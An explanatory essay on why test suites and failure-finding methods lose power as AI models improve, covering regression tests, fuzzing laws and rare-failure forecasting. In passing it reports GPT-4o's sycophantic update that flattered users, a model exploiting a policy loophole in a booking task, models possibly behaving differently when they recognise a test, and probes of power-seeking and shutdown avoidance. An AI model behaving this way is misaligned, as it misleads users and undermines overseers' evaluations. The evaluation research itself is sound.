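# Why failure-finding methods lose power as AI systems improve

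## What does it mean for a test to lose power?

People test an AI system by giving it inputs and judging its outputs. Much of this testing starts from known failures. A user or developer notices a wrong or harmful answer, and the team saves the input and runs it on every later version of the system. Software engineers have worked this way for decades, and many have found that such tests reveal fewer failures over time. With AI models, this can happen within months. When a test stops revealing failures, the system may have become good, or the test may be unable to detect its remaining flaws.

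Suppose a team keeps 100 prompts on which last year's language model failed, and this year's model passes 99 of them. The team has learned that 99 things that used to go wrong went right this time. Bertrand Meyer argued in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008) that a passed test bears on a program's quality only if the same test failed before, because otherwise the pass doesn't show that a failure has gone away. All 99 passes meet that condition. But the team presumably wants to know how the model will behave for its users, and the score is consistent with three different situations. The new model may have few failures left, its remaining failures may lie outside the 100 prompts, or the grader may be passing wrong answers.

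A *failure* is an observed case in which a system does something it should not, or does not do something it should. A *fault* is the underlying defect that produces failures on some inputs. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international board that certifies software testers, makes the same distinction. It adds that some faults cause a failure whenever the code runs, some only in particular circumstances, and some never.

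A bug in Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, shows the difference. In March 2026 the company released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code also cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the resulting failures, which were forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The fault was a single programming mistake, but engineers took over a week to find it, partly because it affected only sessions that had sat idle, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. When the fault is in the language model itself, there is usually no faulty line of code to find, so testers have to infer the fault from the pattern of failures.

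A *grader* decides whether an answer passes. It can be a unit test (a short program that checks another program's output), a person, or another model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A *regression test* is a test that developers keep and rerun to check that a past failure has not returned. The team's 100 prompts are regression tests, though they are easy to mistake for a benchmark.

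### Three explanations for one score

A score of 99 out of 100 is consistent with broad improvement. Better training can remove the cause of a whole family of wrong answers, improving the model on prompts outside the suite as well as those in it. But the score is weak evidence of that wider improvement. Even ten million test runs are, in Meyer's phrase, "a drop in the ocean" of possible cases, and the team has only 100 prompts, all chosen for the weaknesses of a different model.

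In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed a failure in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive test results. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

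Anthropic had a milder version of the same experience a year later. After several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, it added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the length of the model's replies. When users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these, which it had not run before release, showed a 3% drop.

Tests of ordinary software have gaps of this kind too. A test suite can execute every line of a program without checking everything the program should do. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) used an automated tool to extract 20,729 expected behaviours from ten software projects, compared them with the developers' own tests, and estimated that 17.5% of the behaviours had no adequate check.

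The model may also fail on the prompts and the grader may pass it anyway. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), researchers had language models repair faults in existing programs, and some of the patches passed every available test but were wrong. One patch deleted a block of code that handled the case where a file already existed. No test covered that case, so the program's tests, which served as the model's grader, accepted the wrong patch.

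A grader can even have the wrong answer built in. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes and had language models write regression tests for the faulty versions. The tests treated between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour, more than they revealed. The experiment assumes that developers accept the tests without checking them, which is careless but perhaps not unusual.

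Graders also sometimes mark good answers as failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. On another test, CORE-Bench, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers corrected grading errors and ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up. One grading error was rejecting 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. The team with the 100 prompts should therefore read the transcript of the new model's one failure before counting it.

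All three explanations can be true at once. A model may have far fewer failures than its predecessor, with most of the remaining ones outside the test suite and a couple inside it that the grader wrongly passes.

### Yield, sensitivity and discriminative power

"Losing power" can mean several things, and people often switch between them when arguing about ageing tests. *Yield* is the number of new failures a method finds per unit of effort. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a method detects a given kind of failure when the system has it. Yield depends on the system's flaws as well as on the method, so it can fall sharply while sensitivity stays the same.

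Suppose a model has 20 kinds of failure that a team's method can detect, each with probability 0.9 in a week of work. The testers write fresh prompts by the same recipe every week, so missing a failure one week doesn't change the chance of finding it the next. The developers fix every kind the testers find. The testers can expect to find 18 kinds in the first week, which leaves two, then 1.8 in the second week and 0.18 in the third. After that, the method finds almost nothing. Its sensitivity to each of the 20 kinds is still 0.9, so if one of the old failures came back, the testers would very probably catch it.

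If the same model also had ten further kinds of failure, to which the method had a sensitivity of zero, the expected weekly record would still be 18, then 1.8, then 0.18. The team could not tell from the log whether the model had these ten serious problems or none of them.

This limits what anyone can conclude from a falling yield. Meyer considered the number of faults found over time the most important property of a testing strategy, and suggested that managers could use it to estimate how many faults remain. He pointed out that if three weekly runs turn up 550, 540 and 530 faults, the next is unlikely to turn up none, or 100. This reasoning is sensible, but an extrapolation from the faults a method has found covers only the kinds of fault that the method can reach.

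With language models, sensitivity also depends on how many times the testers run each prompt, because the output varies between runs. Anthropic calculates that a model that answers a prompt correctly three times in four will pass three runs in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). A single run therefore has a 25% chance of detecting this failure, and three runs have a 58% chance of detecting it at least once. The same variation slightly biases the team's comparison in favor of the new model, because the team collected prompts on which the old model happened to fail, and that model would probably have passed some of them on a second attempt.

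A test's *discriminative power* is its ability to tell two systems of different quality apart beyond chance. If one model passes each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.97, the weaker model fails three times as often, which its users might well notice. Yet the expected gap in score is two prompts, with a standard deviation of about two, so the weaker model will tie with the better one or beat it in about 22% of comparisons. On 100 harder prompts, where the two models pass 70% and 50%, the expected gap is 20 prompts with a standard deviation of about seven, and the weaker model will almost never come out ahead.

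A suite can therefore have no yield and little discriminative power and still be worth running. Anthropic advises teams to expect a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, and to move tasks into the regression suite once a model has mastered them. It says that a suite at 100% "tracks regressions but provides no signal for improvement". (Researchers call it *saturation* when the best models all score near a benchmark's ceiling and the benchmark can no longer separate them.) It is a mistake to treat a score of 99% as an estimate of how rarely the model fails. That estimate would require knowing the suite's sensitivity to the current model's failures, which the score does not measure.

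### Beizer's pesticide paradox

Boris Beizer, a software engineer, gave the best-known statement of the problem in the second edition of his textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). He wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual", and he called this the pesticide paradox.

The comparison is with a farmer who sprays a field and is left with the insects that the spray does not kill. According to the blog post, Beizer noted that farmers can plant a sacrificial crop for the insects to eat, and he lamented that programmers cannot write sacrificial functions. The claim about testing does not depend on the comparison, which has been criticized partly because software bugs do not breed.

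Later testers changed Beizer's claim about methods into one about individual tests. The ISTQB syllabus cites him for the principle that "tests wear out", meaning that the same tests, repeated many times, become less and less effective at finding new defects. It recommends changing the tests or writing new ones, and makes an exception for regression testing, where repetition is the purpose. Beizer's original claim is more worrying because new tests don't help if the method itself has worn out. If the same people write 100 new prompts by the same recipe and use the same grader, the new prompts will miss what the old ones missed. The testers in the arithmetic above wrote new prompts every week and still found none of the ten kinds of failure that their method could not reach.

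Beizer's sentence contains two claims. The first, that a method is no use against whatever it leaves behind, is nearly true by definition, at least once people have applied the method thoroughly. The second, that the leftovers are *subtler*, is an empirical claim. They might be hard for any method to find, or they might be obvious to someone who looks elsewhere, as GPT-4o's sycophancy was to its users within days.

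### Why test suites grow out of past failures

Even though methods wear out in this way, teams build suites from old failures, mostly because it takes little work. A user's report of a failure often includes the input that caused it and at least a rough idea of what should have happened, which is most of what a test case needs. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures rather than wait until they have hundreds, and to look for more in the bug tracker and the support queue. Such cases reflect how people use the product. Early in development they are also enough, because each change to the system tends to have a large effect that a small sample can detect.

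The other reason is that old faults come back. Meyer complained of the "deplorable propensity" of corrected faults to return, and he made it a principle that every failed execution must yield a permanent test case. The advice has carried over to AI. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite of core workflows and previously observed failures, which runs automatically whenever developers change the model, its prompt templates or the documents it draws on. OpenAI did much the same on a small scale after the GPT-4o episode by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. In *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked about other failures that have no test of their own.

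A suite that grows like this is a biased sample of failures. A failure first has to bother somebody before it is added. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. A model that flatters people may collect approval instead of complaints, and OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. Someone then has to reproduce the failure, which tends to exclude faults like the one in Claude Code that appeared only in stale sessions. Finally, people have to agree that it is a failure. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This reduces noise in the score but also excludes errors that experts disagree about.

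Old failures also tend to record mistakes in only one direction. If every saved case is one where a model should have searched the web and did not, developers may end up with a model that searches for almost everything, and the suite will contain no prompt where searching is wrong. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own web search feature and had to write tests for both directions.

Finally, developers fix the failures in the test suite. Those failures are the most likely to be gone by the time anyone reads the score, so the team should expect a high pass rate whether or not the model has improved elsewhere.

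How much this matters depends on facts that a single score can't show. One is how many failures could remain after a long run of tests finds none, and whether they are harder to find than those already found. Decades of test records for ordinary software should show whether its tests really lose sensitivity over time. It may also be possible to measure sensitivity directly by planting known faults and counting how many a test suite catches. For language models, it is also unclear whether graders that caught a weaker model's mistakes will catch a stronger model's, and whether a model that has trained on a test, or can tell it is being tested, behaves the same in the test as elsewhere. If fixed suites do fail in these ways, replacing their tasks as models improve might restore the lost sensitivity, or the suites might just miss different failures.

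## Why are the remaining failures harder to find, and what does finding none show?

Testing tends to remove the faults that are easiest to trigger first. To quantify this, suppose a program contains several faults, each test triggers fault i with probability pᵢ, and developers permanently remove a fault as soon as a test triggers it. Fault i then survives n independent tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of faults left is Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Each surviving fault still causes failures at its original rate, so if no input triggers two faults at once, the expected failure rate after n tests is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

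Suppose a system has four faults, which appear in a given test with probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and each is fixed once found. On average, the first 1,000 tests find about 2.73 faults and the next 1,000 find about 0.32, almost 90% fewer. Fixing the faults found in the first 1,000 tests cuts the failure rate from about 0.111 to about 0.00046, because those faults caused nearly all the failures. Fixing those found in the next 1,000 only cuts the remaining rate by about half.

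| Tests run | Expected faults found | Expected failure rate left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 1.74 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 2.73 | 0.00046 |
| 10,000 | 3.63 | 0.000037 |

Each remaining fault is as hard to trigger as it was at the start, but the average is harder because the easier faults have mostly been found and removed. The expected failure rate divided by the expected number of faults roughly measures how easy a typical remaining fault is to trigger. Over the first 1,000 tests, it falls from 0.028 to 0.00036.

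This supports Beizer's claim that the leftover bugs are subtler, but only in a limited sense. The probability pᵢ depends on both the fault and how testers choose inputs, so a fault that is rare under one kind of test may be common under another.

### The exponential cost of the next bug

In the table, each tenfold increase in testing also finds about one more fault. Something similar happens in *fuzzing*, running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to provoke failures. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. Böhme and Falk fuzzed 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, for six hours each and repeated this four times. They fuzzed another 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, 20 times for six hours. Six more programs got ten runs of four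 days, except for one that ran for 90 days. The two fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, make random changes to existing inputs and keep any new input that reaches new code.

The results fit two scaling laws. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding linearly more new bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. For the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation in how many extra vulnerabilities the fuzzer found. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical ones. Under their law, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

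Böhme and Falk only simulated the extra machines, though, by dividing every timestamp in their existing recordings by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. The law about finding the same bugs follows almost automatically from that division, but the law about new bugs describes how discoveries actually slowed as the number of inputs grew.

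They explain this with the same reasoning that underlies the table. The chance of finding a particular fault stays near zero until the number of tests approaches 1/pᵢ, then rises fairly quickly and levels off near one. If the faults' probabilities are spread over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort brings a few more faults within reach. In a simulation with 1,000 kinds of behaviour spread out like this, discoveries grew in a nearly straight line with each doubling. The law fails if only one fault is left or all the faults are equally easy to trigger, because doubling the machines then roughly doubles the chance of success until success becomes likely. Some real programs also departed from the line. On three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk fuzzed with AFL, exponentially more effort produced less than linear growth in the number of useful inputs found. On one program,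 growth in the share of branches that AFL reached suddenly accelerated, then followed a second straight line.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, reported a result that they thought might cast doubt on the law. They compared their system, which coordinates up to 128 processor cores, with a single core that ran AFL for the same total computing time. Averaged over 12 programs, the parallel system covered 9% more paths at the smallest total time they compared and 28% more at the largest. They traced the gain to a quirk in AFL, which doubles the effort it puts into an input when changes to that input reveal a new path. If two inputs lead to the same new path, a single core doubles its effort only on the first, while two cores working at the same time can double it on both. On one program, the parallel system doubled its effort 1,501 times and the single core 544 times.

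This is good evidence against Böhme and Falk's assumption that many machines can do no better than one perfectly synchronised campaign. It is weak evidence against the law about new bugs, because it compares two ways of using the same budget. Refuting the law would require discoveries to keep pace with a growing budget.

Böhme and Falk printed a better reply from security practitioners on Twitter. One pointed out that better ways of changing inputs can cut the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a file format wastes far fewer inputs on files that the program rejects at once. In the model, such a method raises some of the pᵢ. Another practitioner drew the opposite lesson, that fuzzing everything a little must be lucrative. This fits the results of a study of 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*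 (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) found that detection rates were high in the early stages.

### What a clean run supports

Eventually a method finds no failures, and the team has to decide what that shows. Suppose a system fails with probability θ on each use, and the team runs n independent tests that represent real use. The chance that all n pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. With a 5% cutoff, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n passes is the θ for which (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ is about 3/n.

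A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such runs. Concluding that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n would also require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

If people use a system ten million times a day, the bound after 1,000 clean tests is 0.3%, which allows up to 30,000 failures a day. After 10,000 clean tests, it still allows up to 3,000. Lowering it to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, as many as the number of times people use the system in three days.

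Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that reported no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the misgrading rate is about one in 930.

The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader detects only a fraction s of the failures, a test records a failure with probability sθ, and the bound rises to 3/(sn). A grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound, and if it misses every failure of some kind, the tests put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

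The bound uses only the fact that nothing failed. A method from ecology gets more information from the same tests by also using what the system did. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", compares a tester to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each test input is like an insect, and the behaviour it produces, such as the path it takes through the program, is like the insect's species. The ecologist wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to an unrecorded species.

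The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n tests. Suppose the tester leaves each behaviour in place after seeing it, and let pᵢ be the chance that a test shows behaviour i. The expected value of f₁ is then Σnpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour. The tester can therefore estimate this chance without knowing any of the pᵢ or how many behaviours exist.

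Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with a checker that detects memory errors. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had taken only 95 paths exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million. AFL's display would have been misleading at that moment, because AFL had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier. The program did not crash during the week.

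If no input has crashed the program yet, a crash would count as a new species. Böhme therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one, and calls it the residual risk. This bound is loose for crashes alone. After 24 hours, the 3/n rule gives about 2.4 in 100 million, roughly a thirtieth of the Good-Turing figure. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it estimates how quickly the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour. But it needs a lot of data. In the four-fault example, the expected number of faults seen exactly once in 1,000 tests is about 0.46, so the estimate would usually be zero or more than twice the true value.

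Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Software behaviour can change abruptly, so the computer scientist John Rushby had seen little reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme replies that modern estimators don't assume smoothness. The reply holds for estimates of the probability of new behaviour under the same sampling method, but these estimates give no information about any particular untested input.

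Forecasts further ahead can go wrong in the way Rushby feared. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. Coverage actually reached 83.3%, because AFL builds on its own discoveries and had suddenly made progress. The guarantees also apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and failures the checker can recognise. For example, a checker for memory errors would not detect an attack that gives a user administrator rights.

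### Hunting for failures or sampling real use

Most testers look where they expect to find problems rather than sampling real use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and compare it with operational testing, which draws inputs with the same frequencies as real use. They ask which leaves the program more reliable after developers have fixed everything it finds.

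To compare debug and operational testing, let qᵢ be the probability that fault i causes a failure in one real use, and dᵢ the probability that one debug test reveals it. (Frankl and colleagues speak of regions of failing inputs instead of faults, because programmers can disagree about which piece of code is to blame.) The expected failure rate in use is Σqᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ⁿ after n debug tests and Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ after n operational tests. Testers usually assume that every dᵢ is larger than the matching qᵢ, in which case debug testing is clearly better. In operational testing, the chance that one test reveals a fault is automatically qᵢ, so the faults that cause the most failures are the most likely to be found.

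Debug testing goes wrong when testers are good at finding faults that hardly matter. They find and fix one bug after another, but reliability barely improves. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". In one of their examples, a program has one large fault that causes failures in 1% of uses and five small faults that each cause failures in 0.1%. The testers can run six tests and want to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less. Debug testers divide the inputs into six groups, one for each fault, and run one test in each. They have a 50% chance of finding each small fault and a 1% chance of finding the large one.

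Using debug testing, these testers will find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testing. Yet they reach the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for operational testing. To reach it, they must find either the large fault or all five small ones, and debug testing gives them only one chance at the large fault, while operational testing gives them six. Debug testing still has a slightly lower expected failure rate, 1.24% against 1.44%, so the better method depends on whether the team wants to reach the target or lower the expected failure rate.

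Which method works better also depends on how many tests are run. In another example, a program has 20 faults, one of which causes ten times as many failures as any of the others. Debug testers are good at finding that fault and very poor at finding the other 19. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.0007, but debug testing has reduced it only to 0.0019 because it has found hardly any of the other 19 faults.

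Only operational testing supports an estimate of reliability. The failure rate in a debug test is an average over inputs that the testers chose, so it could be far higher than the rate in use, if the testers are good at guessing what will fail, or far lower. The 3/n bound has the same limitation. If the model passed all 100 of the first section's old prompts, that would not show that it fails on fewer than 3% of its users' requests.

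For very reliable systems, operational testing takes too long to find the last few faults, so debug testing may be the only practical way to remove them. But debug testing cannot show that it has succeeded, and showing this by operational testing would take an infeasible number of tests. Frankl and colleagues also weight failures only by their frequency. A team that worries more about one catastrophic failure than a thousand trivial ones would have to apply the analysis separately to severe failures, which are usually the rarest.

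### Do these results carry over to AI models?

Much of the testing of language models is debug testing in this sense. The clearest example is red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Test suites built from old failures are another. As debug tests, they don't show how often a model will fail in use.

The model of faults with fixed probabilities fits less well because it assumes that developers remove each fault without creating new ones. Frankl and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it can be false even for ordinary programs. It is much less plausible for a neural network, because retraining adjusts parameters that many behaviours share and so changes many of the pᵢ at once. Some may fall to zero, including those of faults that nobody has noticed, while others rise. For example, the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was meant to be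 an improvement.

Retraining can therefore raise the expected failure rate even as it reduces the number of faults. The four-fault system has an expected failure rate of about 0.00046 after 1,000 tests. If retraining removed every remaining fault but introduced one that causes a failure with probability 0.001 per test, the rate would more than double. The 3/n bound also applies only to a system that stays the same, so n, the number of clean tests, goes back to zero after retraining unless the team has a separate reason to think that the old and new models behave alike.

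For a frozen version of a model, the bound does hold if the tests sample real use. Running the same prompts many times is not enough. A language model's output can vary for the same prompt, so each prompt has its own failure probability, and the overall failure rate is the average across all the prompts users send. Running 100 prompts 100 times each produces 10,000 outputs, which give a good estimate of how often the model fails on those 100 prompts but much less information about the prompts users will send.

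*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts and multiplied the average failure probability by an expected number of queries to predict incidents after release. It found that models with similar benchmark scores could differ by an order of magnitude in expected incidents, a difference that a single run of each prompt could easily miss. But if users ask things that differ from the 90 prompts, the actual number of incidents could be much higher or lower than predicted.

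It is difficult to sample use at random before release, because the use hasn't happened yet. Developers can replay old conversations, but a new model may answer the first question differently, which would lead the user to ask a different second question. People also find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers change their approach when one stops working. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Even OpenAI's small trial with real users did not reveal that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic.

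### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. Developers cannot run billions of tests, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small samples.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces pass or fail with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary test would almost certainly record a pass. The elicitation probability of 0.001 still distinguishes this query from one with a probability of a billionth, which is far less likely to cause a failure.

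They then study how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in queries should therefore raise the highest score by about the same amount. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to higher scores.

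Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0006, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.066. Their scores are about −2 and −1. The line predicts a score of 0 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 0.37, and a score of 1 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 0.69. A team that tested 100 queries once each would probably have seen no failure, although the worst of 100,000 such queries would cause a failure more often than not.

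In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give harmful information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast this likelihood for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some errors were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

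To save computing, the researchers usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of having the model write free answers. The same information can be worded in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full answers and looked for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in a real task.

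Risk can also add up across many queries, even if none is especially dangerous. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that this aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a dangerous answer.

The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they had no data to check this. The forecast for libjpeg-turbo missed a sudden jump only five minutes ahead. A line based on ten data points is also sensitive to which queries were sampled. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it can help when a test set is too small, but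 not when it is unrepresentative, as it would be if attackers adapt.

Reichherzer and colleagues address a different difficulty, which is that safety training can make a particular failure too rare to count. Their method, ALE, estimates how often such a failure still occurs on given prompts. In their running example, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failure from either the original or the retrained model, so they couldn't show whether the training had helped. Direct counting needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

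ALE avoids this problem by making the model worse on purpose. Safety training changes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers reverse that change. They start from the retrained model's probabilities, move back to the original model's, and continue in the same direction until failures are common. They decide how far to go by measuring how much the model's output has shifted, which requires no grading. They then grade one batch of about 1,000 outputs at that setting.

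In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, which gives the failure rate at the amplified setting. The token probabilities of those 124 failures are also used to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes as the amplification is reduced. ALE extrapolates linearly from this slope to estimate the failure rates of the original and retrained models.

Of 41 such estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The larger errors included one estimate five times too high and another about eight times too low. The method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. It needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outside testers of a commercial system usually don't have. All the evidence comes from one model with eight billion parameters that wrote short pieces of code.

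Reichherzer and colleagues also tried a standard alternative called importance sampling, which reweights the amplified model's failures by how likely the target model was to produce them. This works well if both models fail in the same ways. Reweighting can correct for how often a failure appears in a sample, but it can't account for failures that never appear. In one task, none of the retrained model's failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures, and the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high.

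In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unmodified model and keep shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a rule for scoring probability estimates when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The score stays finite when a method returns an estimate of exactly zero, and the user can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

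These methods can measure a rare failure with far less work, but someone must first specify the failure and supply a grader that recognises it. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation before the GPT-4o update, so it had no measurement to extrapolate from.

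## Do the tests of ordinary software really decay?

A test of ordinary software can stop finding failures for three reasons. Developers may have fixed every fault that the test can detect. The program may have changed, so that the test no longer reaches the code where the faults are. Or the test may have broken, so that it doesn't run or gives wrong results.

People call all of these "decay", but they need different responses. If a test has run out of faults to find, its yield has fallen but it is as sensitive as before, so the team should keep it and use other tests to look for new failures. If the test has broken or no longer reaches the relevant code, its sensitivity has fallen too, and someone needs to repair it.

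The encryption library mbedtls shows how an unchanged test can become less thorough as a program grows. Shirai and colleagues analysed 2,247 of its coverage reports, which record the lines of code executed during fuzzing. The library grew steadily while the number of executed lines hardly changed, so the fuzzer covered a shrinking share of the code.

### Old tests fail less often

The most direct evidence on how tests age comes from Ericsson. *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (Feldt, 2013) analysed more than half a million runs of 1,620 automated tests for a product with over a million lines of code. In the main group of 1,040 tests, 11.0% of runs failed in a test's first year, 4.7% in its second, 1.3% in its third and 0.3% in its fourth. In a second group, from a randomly chosen branch of the product, the failure rate fell from 4.1% to 0.1%. Ericsson retired very few of these tests, so most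 kept running long after they had almost stopped failing.

Old tests may fail less often because fewer faults remain in the code they cover. That explanation fits the figures at least as well as Feldt's description of the old tests as less effective. A new test usually covers a new feature, where most of the unfixed faults are, and some early failures probably come from mistakes in the test itself. The log also covers only about two and a half years, so it doesn't follow any test through four full years. The fourth-year rate comes only from the oldest tests in the group, which may always have differed from the later ones.

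Feldt also counted failures, not faults, and one fault can cause many failures. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports 7.7 million breaking tests and builds in three months but only about 20,000 distinct breakages, an average of 385 breaking tests and builds per breakage. The failure rate at Ericsson could therefore have fallen because developers fixed faults faster as the product matured, even if the tests found just as many faults.

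The operating system NetBSD has a longer record. *Empirical Derivations from an Evolving Test Suite* (Ruohonen and Tiwari, 2025) followed its tests from August 2011 to September 2025. The suite grew to more than 11,000 tests, while the number that failed in a typical run stayed broadly stable, so the share that failed must have fallen. In one run in January 2025, 10,226 tests passed and two failed. But failures were noticeably more common from late 2018 to late 2021, when many of the tests were already years old. On average, neither the number of code changes before a run nor whether they touched the system's kernel explained much of the variation in failures.

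In very large suites, almost every test passes almost all the time. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, Memon, Gao and colleagues examined 5.5 million "test targets" at Google, each a single test or a bundle of tests, over one month in 2016. About 91% passed at least once and never failed. Only 1.23% detected a real breakage or its repair. One reason is that Google selects every test that depends, even indirectly, on the changed code. Tests more than ten dependency steps from the change hardly ever broke. The later figures from Kondareddy and colleagues work out to one distinct breakage for every six million pairings of a test with a round of testing.

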